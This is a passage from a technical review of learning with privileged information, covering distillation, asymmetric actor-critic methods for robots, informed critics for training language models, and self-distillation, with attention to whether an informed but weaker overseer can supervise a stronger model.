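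To explain the gains, Lopez-Paz and colleagues assumed three rates at which error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. The rate is 1/√n for the student learning alone, 1/n for the teacher, and 1/n^α for the student learning from the teacher, where α is between ½ and 1. Distillation then has a better guarantee than learning alone if the teacher is simple, α is above ½, and the errors that remain with unlimited data are small for both the teacher and the imitation. They argue that α should usually be above ½ because a soft label contains more information than a plain one, but did not prove it.

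### Gains that came from something else

In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) object that this assumption about α is strong and hard to satisfy, and that the earlier proofs apply only to SVMs. They also reran the experiments. When the notes gave the distance from the boundary, a student trained on 200 examples scored 87% alone and 95% with distillation. The gap fell to three points at 500 examples and one point at 1,000, and at 2,000 both versions scored 95%. When the notes picked out the three relevant features, the gap took 5,000 examples to close.

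The theory predicts faster progress towards the same final accuracy, so a shrinking gap is consistent with it. Provodin and colleagues' other findings are more damaging, because they suggest that the notes did not cause some of the reported gains.

One such gain came from an experiment on handwritten digits, in which the teacher saw 28-by-28-pixel images and the student saw them shrunk to 7 by 7. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had reported a clear improvement after 50 passes through the training data. Provodin and colleagues found that the improvement disappeared when all the models trained for longer. The original comparison also didn't count the teacher's own 50 passes, which had to finish before the student could start.

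In an experiment on the joints of a robot arm, the original code divided the teacher's labels by the temperature T instead of using T to soften them, so the student's targets moved towards zero as T rose. Provodin and colleagues got the best results by replacing the teacher with one that always answered zero, so the student had learned nothing useful from the notes.

Provodin and colleagues found a similar problem with TRAM, a 2022 method by Collier and colleagues. TRAM trains a network whose early layers feed a branch that sees the notes, then trains a second branch without notes on top of the same layers. In a test where 30% of the labels were random, TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network. It learned just as fast when Provodin and colleagues replaced the notes with zeros, which suggests that the gain came from the network's design. Serra-Toro and colleagues had raised a similar doubt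 about SVM+ in 2014, after experiments that used random numbers as the notes.

Provodin and colleagues then compared the methods on four real datasets. The scores below are accuracy for the asteroid and smoking-or-drinking datasets. For the other two, they measure ranking quality, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Task | Notes | No notes | TRAM | Generalized distillation | Teacher, using the notes |
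|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a shopper buy? | Clicks and items added to the basket | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | Age, income and similar facts | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 |
| Is an asteroid hazardous? | Some of its measured properties | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking or drinking | Some of the medical measurements | 69.1 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

The notes improved the teacher on every task, but the students gained nothing. These notes were mostly extra facts about each case, not explanations of it. A click shows something about a shopper's intentions that may be impossible to infer from earlier data, just as the student in the artificial experiment could not infer the noise. The four datasets show that useful information often fails to transfer, but they are a weak test of notes like a pathologist's report, which describes what is visible in the image. Provodin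 and colleagues say that their results do not rule out successful transfer.

### A foundation model trained with its data's recipe

Ding and Akoglu (2026), in *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, found a gain in speed at a larger scale. They trained a model to find outliers in tables of data. Models of this type learn from huge numbers of artificial tables and can then handle a new table without further training. A known program generates each artificial table, and developers normally discard the program afterwards. Ding and Akoglu instead gave the model an encoded description of the program as privileged information.

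The description doesn't exist for real tables, so part of the model learned to reconstruct it from the data. Training began with the true description and gradually replaced it with the reconstruction. On 57 real datasets, the model did about as well after 650 rounds of training as an ordinary model did after 920, and about as well after 700 rounds as the ordinary model did after 1,050. The difference within each pair was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the models were equal, but it suggests that the method needs about 30% fewer rounds.

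When Ding and Akoglu encoded the same descriptions with standard language models, the benefit disappeared, so having extra inputs was not enough. This partly answers the objection that such gains come from the network's design. However, in an earlier test, a set of 100 summary statistics, which anyone can calculate for a new table, produced gains similar to those from privileged information. Some of the benefit may therefore not need privileged information. Ding and Akoglu also note that the theory provides no method for choosing useful notes, so researchers still have to find them by trial and error.

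### When the student is stronger than the teacher

The important question for oversight is whether an informed but less capable teacher can improve a student that is already better at the task. The theory favours a teacher that is a simple model, so the teacher can be weak in that respect. But Vapnik and Izmailov's method of transferring knowledge also requires the rule based on the notes to be more accurate than the student's own rule. An overseer with a complete answer key meets this condition however little it understands, but one whose notes only partly make up for its lack of skill stops meeting it once the student becomes more accurate than the overseer.

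An overseer that is right 90% of the time with notes may help a student that is right 80% of the time, but a student that could reach 95% by learning from correct answers might do worse by copying the overseer. In Lopez-Paz and colleagues' analysis of pure imitation, the limit on the student's error includes the teacher's remaining error. They sum up pure imitation as "whatever my teacher could not do, I will not do". Lowering λ makes the student depend less on the teacher, but it then needs correct answers from somewhere else. Burns and colleagues' students outperformed the weak models that labelled their data, but this theory gives no reason to expect that.

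Faster learning could still matter for oversight, because reliable labels from experts are expensive. An overseer may have 200 trustworthy examples and no way to get 2,000, and the artificial experiments showed the largest gains at that smaller size. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, which start with broad knowledge and may need few labels.

An experiment by Lopez-Paz and colleagues with photographs of objects came closer to oversight, because most of the examples had no labels. The teacher saw clean images and the student saw noisy versions of them. Distillation on 300 labelled images did not help the student, but the student improved significantly when the teacher also labelled the rest of the 50,000 training images. Provodin and colleagues likewise attribute the gains in a 2022 study of distillation to unlabelled data. They calculate that in a simple linear model without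 such data, distillation makes the student's estimates slightly worse. A teacher with better information can therefore be useful for labelling examples that have no labels. In the photograph experiment, though, the teacher and student were networks of the same size, so the teacher did not have to supervise a more capable student.

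## Robot controllers trained by a critic that sees the simulator's full state

Vapnik and Vashist's classifiers learned from correct answers as well as the teacher's notes. A robot usually has to learn without correct answers. It tries movements, gets a reward when something works, and has to work out which movements led to the reward. Practising in a simulator is cheaper and safer than practising on real hardware, and it also provides privileged information. The simulator records the exact position of every object, while a real robot may have only a camera.

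In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) gave the simulator's full state to the critic, the model that predicts future reward. The actor chose the robot's movements from camera images, while the critic received the exact positions and speeds. Only the actor ran on the real robot, so it didn't matter that the critic's inputs were unavailable there.

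### How the actor and critic learn together

Each episode starts from a random position with a random goal. The simulator draws an image of each, and the actor chooses a movement from these images, with some random variation so that it tries new movements. The simulator carries out the movement and stores the exact state, the image, the movement and the reward. The reward is 1 if the object (or arm) is close enough to the goal and 0 otherwise.

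The critic learns from the stored exact states. Given a state and a movement, it predicts the total reward to come, and training moves this prediction towards a target:

target = reward just received + γ × (critic's prediction for the next state)

The discount γ, here 0.98, makes later rewards count slightly less. Bootstrapping means using a model's own later prediction in place of rewards that have not arrived yet.

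Training then adjusts the actor so that the movement it chooses from an image gets a higher score from the critic, which receives the simulator's exact state at that moment. The improved actor collects new episodes, and the cycle repeats.

Because successes are rare at first, Pinto and colleagues also used hindsight experience replay, which stores each attempt again with its goal changed to a position the robot reached later in the episode. Even a failed attempt then contains some successes to learn from.

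### Results on a real robot

In simulation, actors trained with a critic that saw the simulator's full state clearly outperformed those whose critic saw only images. Pinto and colleagues then tested the actors on a real robot arm, with five attempts at each of three tasks.

| Training method | Pick up a block | Push a block forward | Move a block to a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with exact state | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
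| Critic with images only | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Critic with exact state, no hindsight replay | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Critic with exact state, no randomised images | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Imitation of an expert that sees the exact state | 3/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

Five attempts is a small sample, but the difference between five successes and none is hard to attribute to chance. Besides the informed critic, training needed varied textures, lighting and camera positions in the simulated images. Without this variation, the actors performed perfectly in the simulator but failed on the real robot.

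The method has since become common. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, cite later successes in fusion plasma control, drone racing and the driving game *Gran Turismo*.

The critic in these experiments has better information than the actor, but it isn't overseeing a more capable model. Both models start untrained and improve together, and the actor learns the task through the critic's scores. The simulator calculates the reward from the exact positions, so the critic doesn't determine what counts as success. The experiments therefore show how privileged information can speed up learning when the reward is already reliable, but they don't test whether it can make up for an overseer's lack of skill.

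### Why subtracting a prediction adds no bias

Many later methods use the critic differently. The actor chooses among actions at random, with probabilities π(a|h), where a is an action and h is the history of everything the agent has observed and done. Training samples an action and changes its probability according to how much reward followed. Leaving out discounting, the average update is:

average of (reward that followed) × ∇log π(a|h)

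The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the actor's settings, so ∇log π(a|h) is the direction that makes action a more likely.

Rewards vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the action, so training first subtracts a prediction b, called a baseline. Lambrechts and colleagues include the standard proof that this leaves the average update unchanged. The average of the subtracted part is:

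Σₐ π(a|h) · b · ∇log π(a|h) = b · Σₐ ∇π(a|h) = b · ∇(Σₐ π(a|h)) = b · ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇log π = ∇π/π and moves b outside the sum because b is the same for every action. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

For example, suppose a robot pushes with probability 0.6 and pulls with probability 0.4. Pushing earns 10 and pulling earns 8. If a single setting controls the choice, the update is 0.4 times the reward after a push and −0.6 times the reward after a pull. The two possible updates are then +4.0 and −4.8, which average 0.6 × 4.0 − 0.4 × 4.8 = 0.48. Subtracting a baseline of 9 from each reward changes the updates to +0.4 and +0.6, which still average 0.48 but vary far less.

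The proof requires b to be the same whichever action the robot takes. A "baseline" of 10 for pushing and 8 for pulling would make every update zero, and the robot would learn nothing. But b can depend on facts hidden from the actor because, given the history, those facts don't affect which action the actor picks. This makes it safe to give a baseline privileged information, including in the critics for language models discussed in the next section.

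Actor-critic methods usually go further and use bootstrapping as well. They replace the reward that followed with the immediate reward plus the critic's prediction V for the next moment:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The proof covers the last term but not V(next), because the action affects what happens next. V(next) has to be right on average for an agent with that history. Pinto and colleagues' actor also relied on the critic's scores of its actions, so the proof doesn't cover their method either.

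### A critic that gives no credit for looking

*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) showed that a critic that sees only the state generally fails this requirement. The state determines how the world will behave, but the agent's next actions depend on its history. Two agents can be in the same state when only one of them knows where to go.

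Suppose a reward of 1 is behind one of two doors, chosen at random. The agent can open a door immediately or first look behind the doors, for a penalty of 0.1. After looking, it always opens the right door. At this stage of training, it looks in only 10% of episodes and guesses in the rest. With no discounting, it averages 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 when it looks and 0.5 when it guesses, so its overall average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54.

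The state is the prize's location, which looking doesn't change, so a state-only critic must make the same prediction, V, before and after the agent looks. The learning signal for looking is then −0.1 + V − V = −0.1, whatever the value of V. This signal includes the penalty for looking but no credit for what the agent learned.

Under the bootstrapped training rule, the state-only critic's prediction settles at 0.54. A critic that also sees the history predicts 0.54 before looking and 1 afterwards. The average signals for the agent's first action are then:

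| First action | State-only critic | Critic with history and state |
|---|---|---|
| Look | −0.10 | +0.36 |
| Open a door immediately | −0.04 | −0.04 |

With the state-only critic, looking seems worse than guessing, so the agent looks even less often. If it had started by looking in more than a quarter of episodes, the critic's prediction would have been high enough to make looking seem better, and the agent would have learned to look. The bias therefore does the most harm early in training, before the agent learns that information is useful. The bias comes entirely from bootstrapping. If training used the full reward from each episode and the critic supplied only the baseline, looking would correctly score 0.4 higher than guessing.

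Baisero and Amato also found a more basic problem, which is that the critic may have no fixed value to learn. A state's value depends on what the agent will do there, so it must be averaged over all the histories, of any length, that could have led to that state. In general, the probabilities needed for that average are not well defined, so the critic's target can keep shifting as new episodes arrive.

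These problems disappear when each observation reveals the whole state and the agent acts only on its latest observation. Baisero and Amato argue that this was effectively true of Pinto and colleagues' tasks, because the camera saw nearly the whole workspace. If so, the exact positions gave the critic little information that the images lacked, and they helped mainly because the critic didn't have to learn to extract that information from images.

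### Giving the critic the history as well

Baisero and Amato's correction is a critic V(h, s) that sees both the history h and the state s. Averaged over the states that are possible given the history, its ideal prediction equals the value that the policy update needs:

V(h) = E[V(h, s) | h]

The update is therefore right on average if the critic has learned accurate values. A critic that sees only the history is also unbiased in principle, so adding the state doesn't remove any bias. Baisero and Amato suggest that the state helps by giving the critic a clue to what a long history means, which it would otherwise need a lot of training to work out.

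The experiments compared the three critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs of each method per task. Two of the tasks were versions of Heaven-Hell, in which one exit gives a reward and the other a penalty. The agent can find out which is which by taking a detour to a priest. Only the critic with both history and state trained agents that solved these two tasks. It also did best on two shopping tasks and matched the better of the other two critics on the remaining four. The state-only critic was competitive on just one task.

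Baisero and Amato also recorded the critics' predictions for an agent standing at the fork between the exits. The state-only critic gave the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest, while the critic with both inputs learned to give a higher value after the visit.

Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, gave the critic the actor's memory, a compressed record of what the actor has seen, instead of the full history. This critic is also unbiased, because the actor's choices depend only on that memory. In a simulated chase between two quadrotor drones, it learned faster and performed better than the critic with the full history. Its advantage over a state-only critic was only slight, and appeared in an arena with walls, where the actor's history contained information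 that the state lacked.

### Situations that look the same to the agent

Lambrechts and colleagues studied the opposite problem, called aliasing, which affects critics without privileged information. A real agent can't store its whole history, so very different situations may look the same in its memory.

In their example, an agent stands in front of one of two labelled doors. The left door leads to a treasure that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the right door leads to a tiger and no reward. Both rooms are dark and the agent remembers only its latest observation, so it can't tell them apart once inside. If the agent always enters and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the left door has a value of 9 and the right door has a value of 0.

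An ordinary critic gives the dark room a single value of 5, the average of 10 for the treasure room and 0 for the tiger room. Through bootstrapping, it then values both doors at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The actor can read the labels, but it gets no signal that the left door is better. A critic that sees which room the agent is in avoids this error.

Lambrechts and colleagues turned this into an upper limit on the critic's error after a finite amount of training:

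critic without the state: error ≤ ε_learning + ε_fit + ε_shift + ε_alias

critic with the state and the agent's memory: error ≤ ε_learning + ε_fit + ε_shift

The first term shrinks as training continues. The second is the error that remains because the critic's formula is too simple, and the third comes from a mismatch between the situations the critic learns from and those it bootstraps from. The aliasing term depends on how much less accurately the state can be inferred from the agent's memory than from its full history. More training doesn't reduce this term, but giving the critic privileged information eliminates it.

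The limit on the actor's performance improves for the same reason, but another error can get larger. The informed critic's signals vary with the hidden state, but the actor can respond only to what it remembers, so the update may fit these signals less well. The analysis assumes simple linear models and a fixed rule for updating the agent's memory. It identifies a source of error that privileged information removes but doesn't prove that an informed critic always learns faster.

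### When an unbiased critic still needs too much data

An update that is right on average can still take an impractical number of episodes to find a good policy. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved this for the plain method with the corrected critic in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, the number of episodes needed can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, even when different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different observations.

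The reason is that the plain method does only a small, fixed amount of computing for each step of data. These problems are known to need a huge amount of computing, so the method must also collect a huge amount of data. Cai and colleagues' alternative does more computing per episode. It uses the simulator's states to learn a belief function b(z), which estimates how likely each hidden state is, given a short memory z of recent observations and actions. It then updates the policy for every possible memory, including those that did not come up in the latest episodes:

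new π(a|z) ∝ old π(a|z) × exp(η × average of Q(z, s, a) over states s drawn from b(z))

Q is the critic's prediction for taking action a, and η sets the size of the update. The number of episodes now grows only polynomially, but computing time still grows somewhat faster.

The new method earned more reward than the plain one in seven of eight small test problems in which the history reveals the state. These problems had only two or three hidden states, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that applying the method to large neural networks would take substantial engineering. Their theory also assumes that the simulator's information is exact.

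### Choosing what to show the critic

Full access to the state is often unrealistic and may not be necessary. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026) proved in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that giving the critic any signal that depends on the state keeps the update unbiased, as long as the critic also sees the history. The signal could be one extra sensor or the action recommended by an expert that sees the full state. This recommendation can improve the critic's predictions without requiring the actor to copy an expert whose information it lacks.

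All these signals are safe, so the remaining problem is choosing a useful one. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests. One can be run before training and needs only episodes from an agent acting at random. Researchers use the agent's history and action to predict both the episode's later rewards and the candidate signal, then check whether the errors in the two sets of predictions are related. If they are, the signal contains information about future reward that the history doesn't.

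The other test compares a critic trained with the signal to one trained without it, to check whether the signal made predictions more accurate on episodes neither critic had seen.

Ebi and colleagues tried both tests on an artificial problem whose state had five features. The agent observed features 1 and 2, but the reward depended almost entirely on features 4 and 5. The table shows the p-values, averaged over ten runs, and the total reward that agents received in evaluations during training. A low p-value is evidence that the signal is useful.

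| Hidden features shown to the critic | Test before training | Test after training | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106,000 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 108,000 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 108,000 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 110,000 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 123,000 |
| 3, 4 and 5 (full state) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 119,000 |

The critic that saw features 4 and 5 did best in both tests, although it barely beat the critic with the full state in the test before training. Results typically varied by about 18,000 from run to run, so the difference in reward between these two critics is too small to mean much, but leaving out the irrelevant feature did no harm.

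On 12 standard tasks, critics with selected signals usually matched or beat critics with the full state. Critics with the full state did slightly better on one version of Heaven-Hell, and the ordinary critic, which has no privileged information, did best on a simple memory task. On a card-matching task called Concentration, the critic with the full state struggled to learn, probably because most of what it saw was irrelevant.

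## Small critics with answers that train larger language models

In the robot experiments, the actor and critic both started untrained, so neither was more capable than the other. Language models come in many sizes, so researchers can pair a large actor with a much smaller critic and test whether privileged information can make up for the critic's lesser ability.

Small critics also save compute. A critic usually starts as a copy of the actor with an extra output that gives a single number, so it adds a lot of compute to training. Its predictions are often poor too, because the only reward arrives after thousands of tokens. Most recent methods have no critic and instead compare each attempt with the average of its group.

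### Small critics without extra information

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested small critics without privileged information in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters (0.6B) helped an 8B actor improve at maths, but a critic of the actor's own size helped more. A single 1.7B critic could not reliably guide a 14B actor, while a 4B critic could.

Averaging the predictions of two small critics made little difference at first, because both started from the same model, were trained on the same data and made nearly the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues then trained each critic on a different half of the actor's attempts at each problem. Two 1.7B critics trained this way improved the 14B actor, though some of the gain may have come from other changes, such as ignoring tokens on which the critics closely agreed. Larger critics still gave better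 results, so size matters when the critic has no extra information.

Researchers often compare critics by their explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

Here R is the reward an attempt earned and V is the critic's prediction partway through. A perfect critic scores 1, and a critic that always makes the same prediction scores 0. If an actor succeeds half the time, the variance of its reward is 0.25, and a critic with an explained variance of 0.6 leaves a variance of 0.10 unexplained. The measure ignores constant errors, so adding 0.2 to every prediction a critic makes doesn't change its score.

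### A critic that reads other attempts

Liang and colleagues combined small critics with privileged information. Their method, πPPO, modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard actor-critic method for language models. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The actor writes eight attempts at a problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong by checking its final answer.
2. For each attempt, the program randomly picks one right and one wrong attempt from the other seven. If all seven are right, it picks two of them. If all seven are wrong, it picks two and adds the correct answer.
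3. The critic reads the problem, the two labelled attempts and the attempt it is scoring. Before each token, it predicts the chance that this attempt will succeed.
4. Training subtracts these predictions from the attempt's reward of 1 or 0 and adjusts the actor, which never sees the labelled attempts.
5. The critic learns from the same rewards to make better predictions.

One of the paper's examples gives x + y = 25 and xy = 126 and asks for |x − y|. The two labelled attempts begin identically, but the right one subtracts 4xy from (x + y)² and gets 121, while the wrong one subtracts 2xy and gets 373. The attempt being scored solves a quadratic equation instead, and also reaches 121 on the way. A critic that has read both labelled attempts can recognise the 121 as a good sign even if it can't do the algebra.

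Liang and colleagues trained 4B and 8B actors and tested them on five sets of competition maths problems. Before training, the actors solved 14.2% and 16.0% of the problems. In the table below, GRPO and DAPO use group averages instead of a critic, and VAPO is an improved version of PPO.

| Method | Critic | 4B actor: accuracy | 4B actor: explained variance | 8B actor: accuracy | 8B actor: explained variance |
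|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 45.2% | – | 48.3% | – |
| DAPO | None | 46.2% | – | 49.3% | – |
| PPO | Actor's size, uninformed | 43.5% | 0.446 | 47.9% | 0.564 |
| VAPO | Actor's size, uninformed | 45.3% | – | 47.6% | – |
| πPPO | 0.6B or 1.7B, informed | 47.8% | 0.655 | 49.9% | 0.632 |
| πPPO | Actor's size, informed | 50.3% | 0.692 | 51.6% | 0.659 |

The 0.6B critic, which saw the answers, predicted success better than a critic nearly seven times its size that did not, and the actor trained with it solved 4.3 percentage points more of the problems. The 1.7B critic also beat an uninformed critic as large as its actor, by 2.0 points. Access to the answers therefore more than made up for the critics' smaller size, although an informed critic as large as the actor did better still. With the small critic, the 8B actor beat DAPO by only 0.6 points.

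The advantage did not clearly extend beyond maths. On two tests of science and professional knowledge, the 4B actor averaged 59.6% after training with the small informed critic and 59.8% with a small uninformed one. For the 8B actor, the averages were 65.2% and 64.7%.

Liang and colleagues tested what the full-size informed critic had learned by stopping attempts partway, having the actor finish each one 256 times, and comparing the critic's prediction with the actual success rate. Near the end of an attempt, the informed critic's squared error was about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the uninformed critic. The informed critic also rated a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one 94% of the time, compared with 78% for the uninformed critic.

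The critic was much worse at recognising which steps had changed an attempt's chances. The correlation between changes in its predictions and changes in the true success rate was only about 0.2, though the uninformed critic's was close to zero. This weakness matters because the main reason for having a critic is to assign credit to individual steps.

### Why the answer alone helps less

Liang and colleagues also trained actors with parts of the critic's information removed or changed.

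| What the critic saw | 4B actor | 8B actor |
|---|---|---|
| One right and one wrong attempt, labelled | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| The same attempts without labels | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Two labelled attempts with the same outcome | 43.6% | 48.6% |
| The correct answer only | 45.6% | 48.5% |
| Nothing extra (PPO) | 43.5% | 47.9% |

The correct answer alone produced less than a third of the full gain for the 4B actor and about a sixth for the 8B actor. Gains were also modest in *ReDiPPO* (2026), where a critic guided by reference answers raised average maths accuracy by 0.58 to 1.11 points over PPO. A critic that knows the correct answer still has to work out whether a half-finished attempt is likely to reach it.

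A worked solution might help the critic with this. *VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a critic both the solution and the answer, which raised a 4B actor's average on four maths tests from 53.5% with PPO to 55.7%. On logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, the gain was only 0.5 points. The full method also used the solution to adjust the credit given to individual tokens, and reached 56.3% on maths. Replacing the solution with the answer alone in both places reduced this to 54.6%. Because both changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from the critic.

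Wu and colleagues found that giving the critic the solution made its predictions less accurate one fifth of the way through an attempt and more accurate four fifths of the way through. The informed critic was also less well calibrated, meaning that its predicted chances of success matched actual success rates less closely. In contrast, πPPO's critic was more accurate than PPO's at every point tested. One possible reason is that the actor's own attempts show the critic what kinds of mistakes the actor tends to make, while a model solution does not, and the critic has little other evidence early in an attempt.

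The labelled attempts save Liang and colleagues' limited critic from having to solve the problem and work out how the actor behaves, so they can make up for its smaller size. A perfect critic that knew the current actor exactly would predict success equally well without them, because the problem already determines the correct answer and the actor writes its eight attempts independently. Of the two parts of an overseer's error, the labelled attempts therefore reduce only the second, the critic's failure to make full use of its inputs. Liang and colleagues instead describe the advantage as a matter of information. Extra evidence can reduce the uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor, but the labelled attempts leave that uncertainty unchanged.

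### What a critic may see

The proof that subtracting a prediction adds no bias requires that the prediction not depend on which action the actor takes. For language models, Venkatraman and colleagues therefore require the critic's information to be independent of the token the critic is helping to score, given the text so far.

The critic may see reference answers, worked solutions and marking guides if they are fixed before the attempt begins. It may also see other attempts at the same problem and their rewards, because the actor writes those attempts separately. When scoring a token, the critic may not see later tokens in the same attempt, the attempt's final reward, or any feedback that comes after that token. For example, if a coding agent runs its program and gets an error message, the critic may use the message when scoring what the agent writes next, but not when scoring the code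 that caused the error.

A critic with access to the final reward would predict it perfectly, with an explained variance of 1, but subtracting its predictions from the rewards would leave no training signal. The same thing happens in the robot example when each action has a different baseline.

The critic can also learn an attempt's result indirectly, by training on the attempt before scoring it. Venkatraman and colleagues prevent this by adding an attempt to the critic's training data only after the critic has scored it. Wu and colleagues instead update their critic on each new batch before using its predictions on that batch. When they removed this update, average maths accuracy fell from 56.3% to 55.0%. In their setting, keeping the critic up to date with the actor seems to have helped more than keeping its predictions strictly independent of the results.

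A group average that includes the reward of the attempt being scored also breaks the rule, but this violation is harmless. Venkatraman and colleagues show that it only shrinks every signal by the same factor. With eight attempts per problem, each signal is seven eighths as large as it would be if the average left out that attempt.

### Sudoku and other reasoning tasks

Venkatraman and colleagues tested privileged critics on a 4B actor. Each critic started as a copy of the actor, so these experiments varied the critic's information but not its size.

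| Task | What the critic saw | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | The solved grid | Largest gain over an uninformed critic |
| Predicting a program's output or input | Three other attempts and their rewards | Better than the group average, which slightly beat an uninformed critic |
| Mixed puzzles, eight attempts each | The correct answer | Slightly better than an uninformed critic |
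| Mixed puzzles, one attempt each | The correct answer | Kept improving after an uninformed critic had levelled off |

The informed critic led to the highest rewards and had the highest explained variance in all four settings. The differences in both measures were largest for Sudoku and smallest for the mixed puzzles with eight attempts. The rewards were averaged over two or three runs and measured during training, not on separate tests.

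Sudoku shows why a solution can be so useful to a critic. A number may break no visible rule and still make the puzzle impossible to finish. A critic with the solved grid can notice this by comparing two numbers, instead of having to solve much of the puzzle itself.

### Faster learning and overfitting

A better-informed critic can also contribute to overfitting, in which the actor fits a small set of training problems at the expense of general skill. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5B actor on 1,460 maths problems that it could already sometimes solve. Showing the critic the correct answers made the training reward rise faster. The actor's score on a separate competition, AIME 2025, also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then began to fall.

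With about 40,300 problems, the same information sped up training and raised the AIME score. Official solutions also helped a little, though only about 7,300 of the problems had one.

In a third experiment, a language model judged answers to open-ended questions against a marking guide written for each question. Showing the guide to the critic improved its predictions, as measured by explained variance, but didn't improve the actor. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy for a better critic to matter.

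### When a critic's errors do more than slow learning

In all the experiments so far with informed critics, the reward came from outside the critic, usually from a check against the correct answer. The critic only affected how much credit each token received. If training uses the full reward, a bad prediction from the critic makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction. A small critic can therefore be useful without being trustworthy, because it doesn't determine what counts as success. This doesn't protect training from errors in the answer key.

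Slower learning can still do serious harm. On Sudoku, Venkatraman and colleagues' uninformed critic did worse than no critic. They also tried mixing its predictions with the average reward of the other attempts, giving the critic no weight at first and more as its predictions improved. This worked better than the uninformed critic alone on all four tasks, though it still did worse than the average alone on Sudoku. The critic's weight eventually rose higher on Sudoku than on any other task, which suggests that its early mistakes had done lasting damage.

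The protection weakens when training uses bootstrapping, and a setting called λ controls how much bootstrapping there is. At λ = 1, there is no bootstrapping, and every token gets the full reward. Below 1, the final result has weight λⁿ for a token n steps from the end. With λ = 0.99 and 1,000 tokens to go, that weight is about 0.00004, so the critic's predictions determine almost all of the signal. Qi and colleagues found that changing λ from 1 to 0.99 made a stable training run unstable.

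Explained variance can hide this problem. When Qi and colleagues trained a critic on targets that contained its own earlier predictions, its explained variance against those targets quickly approached 1, while the actor's training remained unstable. The critic's explained variance against real rewards was much lower.

A little bootstrapping can be worthwhile despite the risk. Venkatraman and colleagues got significantly better results with λ at about 0.99989, which keeps around 40% of the final reward's weight at the first token of an 8,192-token attempt. Qi and colleagues recommend adjusting λ to the length of each attempt. Their preferred setting keeps only about 8% of the weight at the first token, whatever the length, so early tokens depend heavily on the critic.

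Even without bootstrapping, the guarantee applies only to the average update, and an actor trains on a limited number of samples. Suppose a critic always predicts a 10% chance of success. A method that works one time in five gets an average signal of 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1 whenever the actor tries it, so the actor may settle on it before discovering anything better. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) gives an example with three actions in which subtracting the prediction that minimises noise can leave the learner permanently stuck on a worse action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the true expected reward can ensure that the same type of learner finds the best action. Both results concern simple choice problems, but they show that a critic's errors can affect what the actor ends up learning as well as how long it takes.

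The critic has far more influence on training when its scores replace the reward. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model to write short programs for a simulated user. The model started with a vague description, could ask questions for up to ten rounds, and succeeded if its program passed ten hidden tests. The critic could see the reference program.

The critic first learned from pairs of past conversations about the same task to give higher scores to turns from the more successful one. The actor then wrote 16 possible replies at each turn, the critic ranked them, and the actor was trained to favour replies in the top half over those in the bottom half. The hidden tests influenced the actor's training only through the critic's rankings.

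The actor's success rate rose from 22.4% to 40.4% with a critic that had access to the reference program, but only to 31.2% with a critic that didn't. The latter was less than the 34.4% that Zhou and colleagues achieved by training on pairs of whole conversations with no critic. An 8B model that had access to the program but no training as a critic was only slightly helpful for choosing replies, because their length and format easily skewed its judgments.

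An error in the critic's scoring could now change what the actor learned. The critic normally averaged its score over the tokens in a reply. When Zhou and colleagues summed the token scores instead, the actor wrote shorter and shorter replies, and its success rate fell to 3.6%, even though the critic could still see the reference program.

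## A language model taught by a copy of itself that has seen the solution

Unlike a critic, which scores the actor's output, a teacher shows the actor (here called the student) what to write instead. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given privileged information, such as a worked solution. "On-policy" means the student learns from its own attempts instead of someone else's text.

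Because the two copies start out equally capable, these experiments can test the effect of privileged information alone. They can't show whether a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger model.

### One round of training

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, applied the method to maths. One of their examples asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student sees only the question. The teacher's prompt adds the solution (the derivative is 6x + 2, which gives 14) and asks the teacher to understand it and then solve the problem in its own way. A round of training has four steps:

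1. The student writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher reads the question, the solution and the student's attempt. At each point in the attempt, it gives a probability for every possible next token, but it writes nothing itself.
3. The student gives its own probabilities at the same points, without the solution.
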